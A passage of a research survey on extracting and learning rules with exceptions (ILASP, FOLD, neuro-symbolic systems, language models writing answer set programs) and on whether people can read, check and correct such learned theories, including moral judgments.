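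Vision transformers, which have overtaken convolutional networks on many tasks, have no such filters. They divide a picture into patches and let information flow between all of them, so each concept may be spread over many units. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the transformer's final layer with a new layer and train the model with three goals:

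- images of the same class should produce similar patterns of activity in the new layer, and images of different classes should produce different ones
- each unit's output should be close to 0 or 1
- most units should be inactive for any given image

Padalkar and Gupta then round the outputs and pass them to FOLD-SE-M. The resulting system, NeSyViT, classifies images more accurately on average than the standard transformer, and they describe its programs as concise.

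Short rules can explain very little, however, because the training encourages each unit to respond mainly to images of one class. In the extreme case, the program would contain the rule "it is a bathroom if the bathroom unit is active", which is short and accurate but doesn't show how the network recognizes a bathroom. The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of readability unless we also check how much each condition leaves unexplained.

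Retraining also means the rules describe a new model. This is fine for someone building a classifier from scratch, but not for someone who wants to know why an existing network made a particular decision.

### A network's taste in recipes

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò and colleagues treat the network as a black box. They wanted to describe what it had learned about a person's taste in food, using weak constraints that ILASP learns from comparisons.

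The dataset covers 100 popular recipes from an Italian cooking website. Each of 54 participants ranked 21 of them by sorting three overlapping lists of ten. If a participant's lists contradicted each other about two recipes, the pair counted as uncertain. This gave 210 comparisons per person, about 17% of them uncertain.

They trained a separate network for each person. On comparisons held back from training, the networks were right 82.7% of the time on average. Fossemò and colleagues chose the ten people with the most accurate networks, invented new pairs of recipes, and had each network compare them. ILASP then learned up to five weak constraints from the answers. One of the theories ranks these preferences, from most to least important:

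1. less dairy in first courses
2. less stewing
3. more difficult recipes
4. more meat
5. more vegetables

ILASP slows sharply as the number of features grows, so they also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which summarizes correlated features in a smaller number of components. One version uses the components only to pick the 15 most informative original features, while the other gives ILASP the components themselves. Each cell below gives the average fidelity on new pairs, the number of weak constraints and the running time.

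| Input to ILASP | 45 training pairs | 105 training pairs | 190 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 66.6%; 3.5; 72 s | 71.6%; 5.0; 1.7 h | 65.0%; 5.0; 6.2 h |
| 15 selected features | 68.2%; 3.8; 64 s | 73.7%; 4.9; 16 min | 65.8%; 5.0; 1.9 h |
| 10 components | 70.2%; 1.6; 5 s | 72.4%; 1.6; 13 s | 69.3%; 1.8; 25 s |

Reducing the dimensions saved a lot of time and slightly improved fidelity, but even the best theories disagreed with the network on about one pair in four. Precision and recall, averaged over the three possible answers, stayed below 50%, so the theories must do badly on at least one answer, probably "uncertain". The results were worse with 190 pairs than with 105. Fossemò and colleagues found that the larger sample happened to resemble the network's training data less, and suspect that the network answered less consistently on unfamiliar pairs.

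Learning from the components is fast, but the resulting theories are harder to read because each component mixes all the original features. To explain a theory, Fossemò and colleagues replace each component with the few features that have the largest weights in it. The reader therefore sees a simplified version of the theory ILASP learned, which may agree with the network less often than the full theory does.

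ILASP can do much better on a single comparison. Fossemò and colleagues slightly changed the two recipes many times, collected the network's answers and learned a theory for that neighborhood only. With 105 altered pairs and moderate changes, fidelity rose to 86% and theories averaged 1.4 constraints. With tiny changes, fidelity reached 98% with a single constraint. The 98% doesn't mean much, because after tiny changes the network usually gives the same answer to nearly every pair, and the only test is whether the theory reproduces the answer for the original pair. The averages also leave out the 5–10% of comparisons for which ILASP returned an empty theory.

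These theories describe a network, but we may care more about the person. Fossemò and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10. They replaced ILASP's weights and priorities in each extracted theory with ones based on the ratings, then compared the two versions. With 15 selected features and 105 pairs, the versions agreed on 61% of comparisons. This check can't reveal a consideration that the extracted theory missed, because both versions contain the same features.

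ILASP was also trained directly on the participants' own comparisons, without a network. With 15 selected features, the theories it learned predicted 77.5% of the held-back comparisons, but learning took about 43 hours. With 10 components, learning took 25 seconds and the theories predicted 71.8%. The networks averaged 82.7% across all 54 participants, but the ten in this test had better networks than most, so their readable theories are probably more than five points less accurate than their networks. Even so, learning directly from the original judgments makes sense to try when they are available and the goal is to describe the person. Extraction is more useful when the judgments are missing or private, or when the goal is to check the network itself, for example for prejudice.

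### The same answers from a different computation

Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a network works the way the rules do. The tiny network for secrets agrees with the nested program about confidences, dangers and handling on all eight combinations of features, but it only computes a sum and contains no exceptions. Suppose somebody later records how serious each danger is and enters 2 for a threat to several lives. If the secret is confided and somebody is handling the danger, the score is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the network does not withhold the secret. The nested program does withhold it, because in that program handling cancels any danger, however serious.

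Nobody could have discovered this from the original eight combinations. Looking inside the network helps only if we test what we find there. Sawant and Krejčí note that a hidden layer can contain information that the network doesn't use for its answer. They describe a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and change the parts to see whether the output changes as expected. We could test extracted rules in the same way. If a rule makes danger an exception, switching off the units that represent danger should restore the default answer.

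The difference also affects whether correcting a rule changes the system's predictions. A participant who deletes the line about stewing changes the theory, but the network still ranks stews as before. In NeSyFOLD, the rules make the predictions, so editing a rule changes what the system does, although it can't fix a filter that misidentifies a sink as a bathtub.

### Learning to see and learning the rules

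Systems that learn rules from raw data need a network to recognize features and a rule learner to combine them. *FF-NSL* (2021) runs the two in sequence. In one test, a network already trained to recognize playing cards labels the pictures, and the rule learner learns from those labels how to tell who wins the game. Other tests include checking Sudoku grids and classifying indoor scenes. Because the network was trained on labeled examples of the features, the rules refer to things a reader would recognize. But when the network misclassifies a card, the rule learner gets a wrong feature, and nothing it learns can improve the network's recognition.

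NSIL, which Daniel Cunnington and colleagues published in 2023, trains the neural network and the rule learner together. It needs labels only for the final outcome, such as who won a card game. The current rules indicate which features would explain each outcome, the network trains to recognize those features, and its output guides the next round of rule learning. People don't have to label each card, but those labels were also the evidence that tied each feature to its name.

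*Symbol grounding* is the problem of making sure such features mean what they should. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a common failure, the reasoning shortcut, in which a system reaches correct answers using the wrong concepts. Suppose a network reads letters about secrets and reports whether each one involves a confidence, a danger and somebody handling the danger. The nested program then decides whether to withhold the secret. The network could learn to report a danger every time, and to report "handled" whenever there is no danger *or* somebody is handling it. The program and all its decisions would be correct, but its explanation for withholding a harmless secret would be that there is a danger and somebody is handling it.

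Other systems build the rules into the network. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, use layers that behave like "and" and "or", then extract logical rules after training. Their models perform about as well as ordinary neural networks and can handle 200 classes, where FastLAS fails to learn. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains an image network together with logical formulas on tic-tac-toe boards whose X's, O's and blanks are handwritten digits. Each of the network's three output units is named only after training, for the symbol it consistently responds to. Deep Arguing, which trains a network together with a graph of past cases, also learns features that are unnamed at first.

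Checking three units on a tic-tac-toe board is easy because everyone agrees on what an X is. For the letters about secrets, a person would have to read a sample and label the dangers independently. Even one harmless letter would reveal the shortcut, because the network would indicate a danger in it.

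## Language models as authors of rules and exceptions

Large language models can read a description of a case and write logic programs, so they can do work that the methods described so far leave to people. A model can name the features, record the facts of each case or propose the rules. Because it can get any of these wrong, most systems pass its output to a solver, which computes what the rules imply, or to a symbolic learner such as ILASP, which searches for rules that fit the examples.

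### Who does what

LLM2LAS, the system in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, uses ILASP rather than a language model to produce the rules. It learns from short stories with questions and answers. In one story, Mary is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves, and the question is what Mary is afraid of.

The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, translates the sentences into the facts `be(mary, mouse)` and `be_afraid_of(mouse, wolf)`. It also helps to write the mode bias, the list of predicates that learned rules may contain. The solver Clingo tries to answer the question using the rules learned so far. If the answer is wrong, ILASP looks for a better theory. For Mary, this rule would work:

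```
be_afraid_of(X, Z) ← be(X, Y), be_afraid_of(Y, Z).
```

It has no exceptions, because nothing in the story requires one. Stories about events do involve a default, written by hand by the designers, that whatever is true stays true unless something ends it. ILASP can then learn the exceptions, for example that John stops carrying a football when he drops it. People also choose some of the vocabulary. The printed prompt for translating sentences supplies the predicate names `go_to` and `be_in` and three sample translations.

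### One pass through the loop

In other systems, the language model also writes the rules and revises them when the solver finds a mistake. Suppose case f of the nine secrets is given as a letter. Ana has told Ben in confidence that she stopped taking her heart medicine, and nobody else knows.

1. The model translates the letter into `confided(f)` and `danger(f)`.
2. It proposes the rule "withhold if confided".
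3. The solver derives `withhold(f)`. The label is "do not withhold", so the system reports the mismatch to the model.
4. The model adds an exception:

```
withhold(X) ← confided(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) ← danger(X).
```

5. The solver runs the new program on all nine cases. Cases f and g now come out right, but case e, in which somebody is handling the danger, comes out wrong. On the next pass, the model can fix this by adding "not handled" to the rule for `ab0`.

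The solver can only check what follows from the facts it receives. If the model leaves the danger in Ana's letter out of the facts, case f has the same facts as case a, and no general rule can separate them. The model gets the same error message as it would for a bad rule, and may then list f by name as an exception. Somebody has to compare the facts with the letter to find the real mistake.

### Writing a whole program from examples

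*Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) gave nine models an empty file, 100 training examples and an hour to write a complete answer set program. The models could edit the file and run the solver on any training example. The program had to answer questions about pictures or short videos. The models didn't need to look at any images, because they received the contents of each scene and the steps of each question as facts. They wrote the rules that connect the two.

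CLEVR contains artificial scenes of simple shapes, GQA contains photographs, and CLEVRER contains videos of colliding objects. The table gives the percentage of 200 new questions that the programs answered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Model | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER | Rules written for GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 343 |
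| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 92.8 | 92.7 | 274 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 41.8 | 86.7 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 85.0 | 58.3 | 237 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 42.2 | 85.0 | 39.8 | 105 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 79 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Program written by people | 100 | 77.5 | | 57 |

The weakest models mostly failed before their rules could be tested. Every session with gpt-oss-120b ended after one or two actions, gpt-oss-20b usually called its tools in the wrong format, and most of Qwen 3.5 9B's programs contained syntax errors. GPT-5's programs always ran, but over all its runs they gave no answer to 13.5% of the questions and a wrong answer to 14.0%.

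The loop seems to help a great deal. When Higuera Ruiz and colleagues asked for a program in a single reply, with ten examples in the prompt, Sonnet scored 61% on CLEVR, compared with 100% with the loop. On GQA its score fell from 99% to zero, and none of its programs ran. The exception was GPT-5, which scored 50% on GQA in a single reply and 42% with the loop. They conclude that the loop caused the lower score, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since there were three runs each and the loop's scores had a standard deviation of almost ten points.

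High accuracy didn't guarantee sensible rules. One of Sonnet's GQA programs answered all 200 questions correctly, yet one of its rules classifies anything labeled "liquid" as a place. The rule presumably fits some quirk in how people labeled the photographs, but it would also classify a glass of juice as a place. A reader who reaches this rule can spot the mistake in seconds, but the program is so long that they may not reach it.

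These tasks don't test exceptions much. The programs mostly look up colors, count objects and follow relations, and rarely have to resolve a conflict between two defaults.

### Finding the exceptions to a default

*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) directly tests whether language models can write rules for exceptions. Each of its 600 problems contains a default and several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects in which the default sometimes fails. The model has to write one rule for `Ab`, the abnormality predicate, that accounts for the failures in all the worlds. The rule may use only certain predicates and can't name individual objects. Unlike the learners described earlier, the model gets no labels marking the exceptions.

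One of the defaults has this form:

```
if x is related by R to something that is P, and x is not Ab, then x is Q
```

We could read the rule as "anyone who supervises a night worker carries a pager". Suppose the supervisors who break this rule all have a deputy. Defining `Ab` as "has a deputy" exempts them, so the rule holds in every world. But this definition also marks everyone else who has a deputy as an exception, and a good definition marks as few people as possible. The actual problems use only the letters P, Q, R and S, so knowledge about pagers can't help the models.

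The problems come in three settings:

- *Full* (195 problems): the model sees all the facts, and anything not listed is false.
- *Partial* (243 problems): some facts are unknown, and the rule must work for at least one way of filling them in.
- *Skeptical* (162 problems): some facts are unknown, and the rule must work for every way of filling them in.

A rule is valid if it repairs every world in the problem. "Extra exceptions" in the table is the number of objects per world that valid rules mark beyond the minimum needed. Size is the number of symbols in the formula, so "has a deputy" has a size of 5. Batzoglou tried each rule on five new worlds.

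| Model | Valid on given worlds | Extra exceptions | Size | Valid on new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1.05 | 15 | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98% | 1.30 | 12 | 70% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 1.55 | 11 | 81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95% | 1.51 | 11 | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 1.25 | 22 | 62% |
| Grok 4 | 89% | 1.21 | 17 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 0.42 | 66 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 | 77% | 1.23 | 17 | 50% |
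| Kimi K2 Thinking | 72% | 1.84 | 11 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 3.04 | 7 | 19% |
| Hermes 4 | 2% | 2.80 | 7 | 3% |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the minimum number of exceptions, but its formulas were very long and usually failed on new worlds. It seems to have described the exceptions it saw one small group at a time, which is close to listing them by name. Across models that solved the same problem, rules no longer than the one used to generate the worlds stayed valid on new worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer rules.

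Opus 4.6's rules were valid on the given worlds in at least 98% of problems in every setting. On new worlds, they were valid in 87% of problems in the full setting, 51% in the partial setting and 49% in the skeptical setting. Rules that stayed valid tended to mark about one more unnecessary exception per world in the full and partial settings, but hardly any more in the skeptical setting.

Validity on new worlds can also be misleading by itself. In some problems, a model may define `Ab` as "supervises a night worker", which makes an exception of everyone the default would cover. This rule can never fail on a new world, but only because the default no longer applies to anyone. We therefore also need to count the extra exceptions. Even the better models' rules marked more than two per new world.

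Batzoglou gave each model one attempt and no feedback from the solver, so the results don't show how well the loop would work on these problems. He also didn't run ILASP or any other symbolic learner for comparison. The models he tested date from March 2026 or earlier and don't include Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did well in the picture task. Neither study covers models released since.

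### Translating defaults that the text already states

Sometimes a text states its rules and exceptions, and the model only has to translate them. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) presents LLM+ASP, a method for such problems that has no labeled examples to check against. The model writes a program, Clingo runs it, and the model reads the output and either accepts the program or revises it.

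They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, all older than most of the models in *ABD*. Two of their tests come from MultiLogicNMR, a benchmark of defaults, exceptions and conflicting rules. Another, BoardgameQA, contains contradictory information and states which rules have priority. For comparison, the models also wrote programs for a solver based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which uses ordinary monotonic logic. These are average accuracies without any reference guide in the prompt:

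| Task | Model alone | With answer set programs | With SMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it hold cautiously? | 59.0% | 92.9% | 35.8% |
| Does it hold bravely? | 52.9% | 84.3% | 35.0% |
| BoardgameQA | 84.7% | 82.1% | 60.1% |

Answer set programs helped most where the model would otherwise have had to keep track of several answer sets itself. They didn't help on BoardgameQA, where the text already gives the order of priority. With SMT, the models answered "unknown" to 94.5% of the cautious questions, although that was the correct answer to only about a third of them. An expert can often write out the missing closed-world assumption in ordinary logic, but the models mostly didn't.

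Ishay and Lee call self-correction the main source of the improvement. Across all their tasks, which also include logic puzzles and planning, revisions raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0% when the prompt contained a short guide to the language. But on the brave questions the average rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%, and three of the five models got worse, including DeepSeek V3, which fell from 71% to 55%.

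A likely reason is that the model has to judge its own program. Revisions almost eliminated syntax errors in the puzzle programs, but a program that runs can still misstate the problem. Of the answers each model accepted, 5% were wrong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3. Labeled cases would expose many of these mistakes, because the program's answer would differ from the label, but they would miss mistakes in rules that no case tests.

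### Mistaking a default for a strict rule

To translate "birds fly" correctly, a model has to recognize that the sentence allows exceptions. Linguists call such sentences generics. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. The models included GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 70B, so this evidence is also fairly old.

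Some patterns test whether a specific default overrides a general one, as when penguins don't fly although birds do. Others test whether a default still applies to other cases after one exception. If heavy blocks are normally on the table and heavy block A isn't, we can still assume that heavy block B is. In the Nixon diamond, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Nixon is both, so we should draw no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist.

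Several leading models did well on these patterns, but most models either failed to distinguish what follows by default from what follows strictly, or treated generics as statements about every member of a group. Asking models to reason step by step often lowered their accuracy. The drop averaged 11 points among models that had scored above 75% without it, although the effect varied widely.

A model that makes this mistake while writing a program might turn "confidences should be kept" into a rule with no exception. If it also writes "dangers should be disclosed" as a strict rule and forbids doing both, the program has no answer set for case f, and the solver would detect that. But if the text never mentions danger, the strict rule about confidences runs without an error and is wrong only when a case involves danger.

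Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the answers against expert judgment rather than human behavior. They note that people often resist applying a default to something that is already an exception to another default. For example, if heavy blocks were also normally red, people might resist concluding that block A is red because it is already an exception to another default. A model could therefore lose points for reasoning as many people do.

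### Models as the source of moral labels

One way to avoid the expense of collecting moral judgments from people is to have a language model label the cases too. MoralExceptQA (2022) was an early test of how models handle exceptions to moral rules. According to *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), it showed that the models of the time didn't capture how flexibly people adapt their judgments to the context. Those models are long out of date, but newer evidence raises doubts about whether a model's moral answers agree with each other.

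Nokhiz and colleagues asked models to judge a scenario from the standpoint of one ethical theory (deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics). They asked three differently framed questions about each scenario, translated the answers into formal logic with help from Gemini and human annotators, and checked each pair of answers for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the scenario and the theory.

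That is a lot, but the experiments covered only three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, so we can't infer how often the largest models contradict themselves. The translation into logic may also create contradictions. If one answer is that lying is wrong and another is that lying to protect someone is permissible, the two conflict as strict rules but are compatible as a default and its exception. The questions introduced slightly different moral tensions, so some of the conflicting answers could be reasonable exceptions of this kind.

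If a model's answer depends on how a case is worded, a learner receives conflicting labels for the same case. As with the car buyers who contradicted themselves, the learned theory wouldn't show the conflict.

Perfectly consistent labels can be wrong too. Suppose a model treats any danger as decisive and labels case e "do not withhold". A learner could then fit all nine labels with "withhold if confided, unless there is danger". This theory is short and readable, but it contradicts the people who judged that the secret in case e should be kept. Testing it on more of the model's labels would only measure how well it matches the model. Only human judgments of the same cases can show whether the model agrees with people.

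Language models may be more useful for choosing what to ask people. Once a solver has found a combination of features for which two theories that fit the examples give different answers, a model can turn that combination into a realistic story for people to judge. Someone would still have to check that the story contains those features and no others that might affect the verdict.

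## Whether people can read, check and agree on a learned theory

People may not understand learned rules, even though the rules consist of words and simple logic. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a way to test whether they do. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, he called a program a strong learner if it expresses what it has learned in symbols, and an ultra-strong learner if people who study its output then do the task better than they could by themselves. FOLD and ILASP are strong learners by design, but only experiments with people can show whether they are ultra-strong.

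### Teaching people with learned programs

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues published the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning in 2018. They gave 43 cognitive science students an invented chemistry problem whose hidden rule has the same structure as "is a grandparent of". Of the 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 points out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing the rules that an ILP system had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first studying the examples, averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain the whole improvement.

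But these students already knew logic programming, and the rules contained no exceptions. Even so, those who started with the rules got more than a third of the answers wrong.

Muggleton and colleagues also tested invented predicates with 78 students, using family relations. Defining "great-grandparent" from "mother" and "father" takes eight rules, or three with an invented predicate for "parent". The shorter version helped at most slightly, and only when all the names were meaningless and students hadn't yet tried to name the relation. Students who could give a program its ordinary name did much better. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 points out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. These students may have found the name because they understood the program, but replacing a label such as `ab0` with words still seems sensible.

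Invented predicates can also slow readers down. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which people took longer when a text defined a new concept and reused it than when it repeated the full description each time. FOLD's abnormality predicates are such concepts, so they may make a program slower to read even when they make it shorter.

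### When learned rules make people worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) used a board game in which players win by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as tic-tac-toe but looks different enough that most people wouldn't recognize it. An ILP system learned how to win in one, two or three moves. The researchers turned its rules into text and pictures and showed these to half of 58 people recruited online. The other half saw only examples with the correct moves.

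| Positions to win in | Effect of the learned rules |
|---|---|
| one move | no clear difference |
| two moves | better than learning from examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| three moves | performance fell after the explanation (p = 0.005) |

The two-move strategy is short. You make a move that leaves you with two ways to win on your next turn and your opponent with none. The three-move strategy includes the two-move strategy and also requires you to consider your opponent's reply.

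Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". A theory can harm people's performance if it is too complex for them to learn, and it won't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly. Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' descriptions of their strategies that the online group could manage about two rules and a group of students about four, while the three-move strategy needs seven. These limits come from the same experiments they are used to explain, so they still need testing on new people.

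The evidence is also limited. Three earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe found no consistent effect, and the student comparison had only nine people. The 58 online participants were those out of 90 who had middling scores before training.

Teaching in stages may make complex theories easier to learn. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understood more when they learned concepts in order of increasing complexity. For the nested theory about secrets, people would learn the default first, then the danger exception, then the exception for dangers that somebody is handling.

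Language models could translate learned programs into ordinary prose, but their explanations don't necessarily help either. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations that language models had written from a learned program, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The groups' performance did not differ significantly on the circuit task or on two related tasks.

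In an exploratory analysis, the expert explanations helped the 56 people who had started well, but the models' explanations did not. Yet the language models that judged the explanations had rated the longer, model-written ones above the hand-made templates from earlier studies. For one task, they also gave high scores to explanations that made the serious mistake of ignoring the circuit's structure. The study used models from early 2025, and newer ones may explain better. But we would have to test that with people, because the judges' scores didn't predict how well people learned.

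### Exceptions and rankings are mostly untested

None of these experiments compared nested exceptions with flat rules, or ranked rules with unranked ones. The three-move strategy comes closest to a test of nesting because it contains one strategy inside another. But it is also longer than the two-move strategy, so we can't separate the effect of nesting from the effect of length.

*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) provides the closest evidence on priorities. It reports a survey, sent to 70 undergraduates, that asked them to apply models learned by five methods. They were least accurate with a decision list. The paper suggests that the order of the rules caused the difficulty, but the five models also differed in the rules themselves. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) proposed a study with domain experts on whether unordered rules are easier to understand.

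The order matters because a reader can't interpret the seventh rule of such a list without knowing that the first six don't apply. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) warns that lists of more than about ten rules can be surprisingly hard to interpret. But good software can help. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used a visual tool to answer questions about a list of 20 rules, and were right most of the time. They took longer when they had to compare several rules.

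Even a short rule can mislead someone about what the program will do. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that people use both a rule's text and its purpose to decide what it covers. Suppose someone confided the plan for a surprise party that is now over. A reader who thinks about the purpose of secrecy would expect the program to let us talk about the plan. The program still withholds it, because it checks only whether somebody confided the secret and whether anyone is in danger.

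People's impressions of a rule are a poor substitute for testing how well they understand it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found that people judged longer rules more plausible on some data sets, so a reader might trust a long rule more than a short one without understanding it any better.

### Predicting, finding faults and repairing

Someone who supervises a learned theory needs to predict its verdicts, notice when a verdict is wrong, and repair the theory without breaking other cases. The experiments with learned programs mostly measured how well people could apply rules to new cases, which is closest to prediction. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) also asked people to verify answers against a set of rules. But people can apply a rule and verify answers against it perfectly even when the rule is morally wrong.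 To notice that it is wrong, they need their own opinion about the case and a reason to look at it.

Repairing a theory is even harder. In the nested program and its ABA version, one extra line adds an exception for secrets that people have released us from keeping. In the flat version, we have to add "not released" to both rules, "withhold if confided and no danger" and "withhold if confided and handled". If we change only the first, the program still withholds a released secret whenever somebody is handling a related matter. The flat version is shorter and probably easier to apply, but easier to repair incorrectly.

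Nesting doesn't prevent bad repairs. If the person handling a danger in a new case is doing nothing, a reader might delete the rule that makes `handled` cancel the danger. This fixes the new case but breaks case e, where silence was right. Running the edited program on all nine original cases would reveal the mistake. The reader could then replace `handled` with a more precise condition, such as "somebody is handling it effectively".

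A useful experiment would give three groups the same theory in different forms: nested exceptions, flat rules or ranked defaults. Each group would predict verdicts, look for a planted mistake and then correct it. We would learn more about supervision from counting the cases that each correction fixes and breaks than from a prediction test alone.

### Clear rules with unclear predicates

A readable rule can depend on a decision that people cannot read. In the rule "do not withhold a secret if there is danger", for example, a neural network may determine from letters whether `danger` is true. People cannot tell from the rule how the network does this or how often it is wrong.

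Suppose the program receives 1,000 letters containing confided secrets. Fifty describe a danger, the other 950 are harmless, and nobody is already handling the situation in any of them. The network detects 45 of the dangers, misses five, and wrongly reports danger in 38 harmless letters. The program therefore makes 43 mistakes even though its rules are correct, so someone who reads only the rules would find nothing to correct.

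The overall error rate can also hide which group the mistakes affect most. If ten of the dangerous letters are in a language the network reads poorly, it might miss four of those ten and only one of the other 40. The same rule would then fail on 40% of the dangerous letters in that language and 2.5% of the rest.

Missed dangers are particularly serious, because negation as failure treats them as absent. Errors also become more likely as the number of unreliable predicates grows. If three independent predicates are each right in 95% of cases, all three are right in only about 86%. Retraining the network can also change the program's verdicts without any change to the theory.

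Reviewers therefore need to check the predicates separately. They could write a definition of `danger` and ask people who can't see the network's outputs to label some letters. If they check only letters the network labeled as `danger`, they won't find the five it missed. A random sample of 100 of the other 917 letters has about a 44% chance of including at least one of those five, so it would help to focus on letters for which the network's outputs were uncertain.

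If a word such as "harm" includes a moral judgment, accurate labels aren't enough. Two people may agree on every fact in a letter and still disagree about whether embarrassment counts as harm. Readers can't tell from the rule alone whose judgment the network learned to follow.

### Predicting judgments directly

Some systems learn to predict moral judgments from text, without anyone coding features or writing rules. The best known is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021. They trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations. Delphi can give a verdict on any situation described in a sentence, whereas a theory with three predicates is limited to three features.

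*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four older open models on a sample of 2,024 of these judgments. Each model labeled the examples itself, choosing answers that fit together. Every model agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time, which was about as good as training on human labels or better. Such predictions can be quite accurate, but they don't include a list of exceptions that a person could check.

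When people can't read what a model has learned, they have to test it. To look for bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 identities, such as nationalities and religions, giving 8,094 combinations. A rule that gives everybody a right without mentioning identity treats all 213 the same, so nobody has to test each combination. But if an opaque classifier decides who counts as "everybody", the rule no longer guarantees equal treatment.

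Alizadeh and colleagues gave this test to their four models. The chat versions failed on about 10% of the statements, and the self-labeling method on about 4%. But the models did better when the statements used "should have the right" instead of "have the right". Some answers counted as failures may therefore be descriptions of injustice in the world rather than approval of it.

A prediction can also omit the reason behind a preference. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. If she learned that she was already immune, she would no longer have this reason, but a model with only a single score for how much she values vaccination would still predict that she wants the vaccine. He proposes representing how each outcome affects other outcomes that the person values.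 Lists of exceptions also omit reasons, since a rule that makes danger an exception doesn't show why danger matters.

### Compressing judgments into principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed in 2024, produces a short list of principles that people can read. It starts with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which answer people preferred. A language model suggests principles that might explain the choices, and the method groups similar suggestions, tests them on the data and keeps a few. Another model then uses the list to reproduce the original preferences.

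For the secrets, the list might contain "keep confidences" and "warn people about danger". When each principle is tested separately on the nine cases, the first is right in five of the seven cases it applies to, and the second in three of four. Both look useful, but they conflict in cases e, f and g, and neither applies to case i, so the list alone settles only the other five cases.

A language model could still get all nine right by using common sense to resolve the conflicts. The reader would then know the principles but not how the model chose between them. Adding "danger comes first unless somebody is handling it" to the plain-language list would fix this example. Explicit logic has a further advantage, because a solver always applies the rule the same way.

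| | Direct prediction | Plain-language principles | Exceptions and priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| New situations | any text | any text | only the recorded features |
| What resolves a conflict | the network's weights | a language model's reading of the list | a written rule or ranking |
| How to correct it | retrain and test again | edit a sentence and test again | edit a rule and recompute the verdicts |
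| Main hidden part | the whole decision | interpretation of the principles | how the features got their values |

Exceptions and priorities can also reduce accuracy. The readable theories were probably more than five points less accurate than the networks in the recipe experiment, and about six points less accurate than a decision tree in the football study. None of these studies tested all three approaches on the same moral judgments, so we don't know how much accuracy would be lost on those.

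We could combine the approaches by letting a language model read the situation, using written rules to decide common conflicts, and passing unfamiliar cases to a person. But the language model would then supply the predicates, so it would need the checks described above.

### People who understand a rule may reject it

A team might ask people to approve a learned theory before using it. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020) suggests that approval alone is weak evidence that people understand a theory. People who disagreed with a fairness rule tended to understand it better than those who agreed, perhaps because they had to understand the rule to see what was wrong with it. It therefore makes sense to ask people to apply a theory to a few cases before they vote on it.

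People also disagree about the cases themselves. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) gives six examples involving rules such as not interfering with other people's property. The share of people who answered "yes" ranged from 3% to 88%, with two of the examples at 32% and 70%. A theory that always gave the majority's answer would match, on average, about 84% of the individual answers in these six examples.

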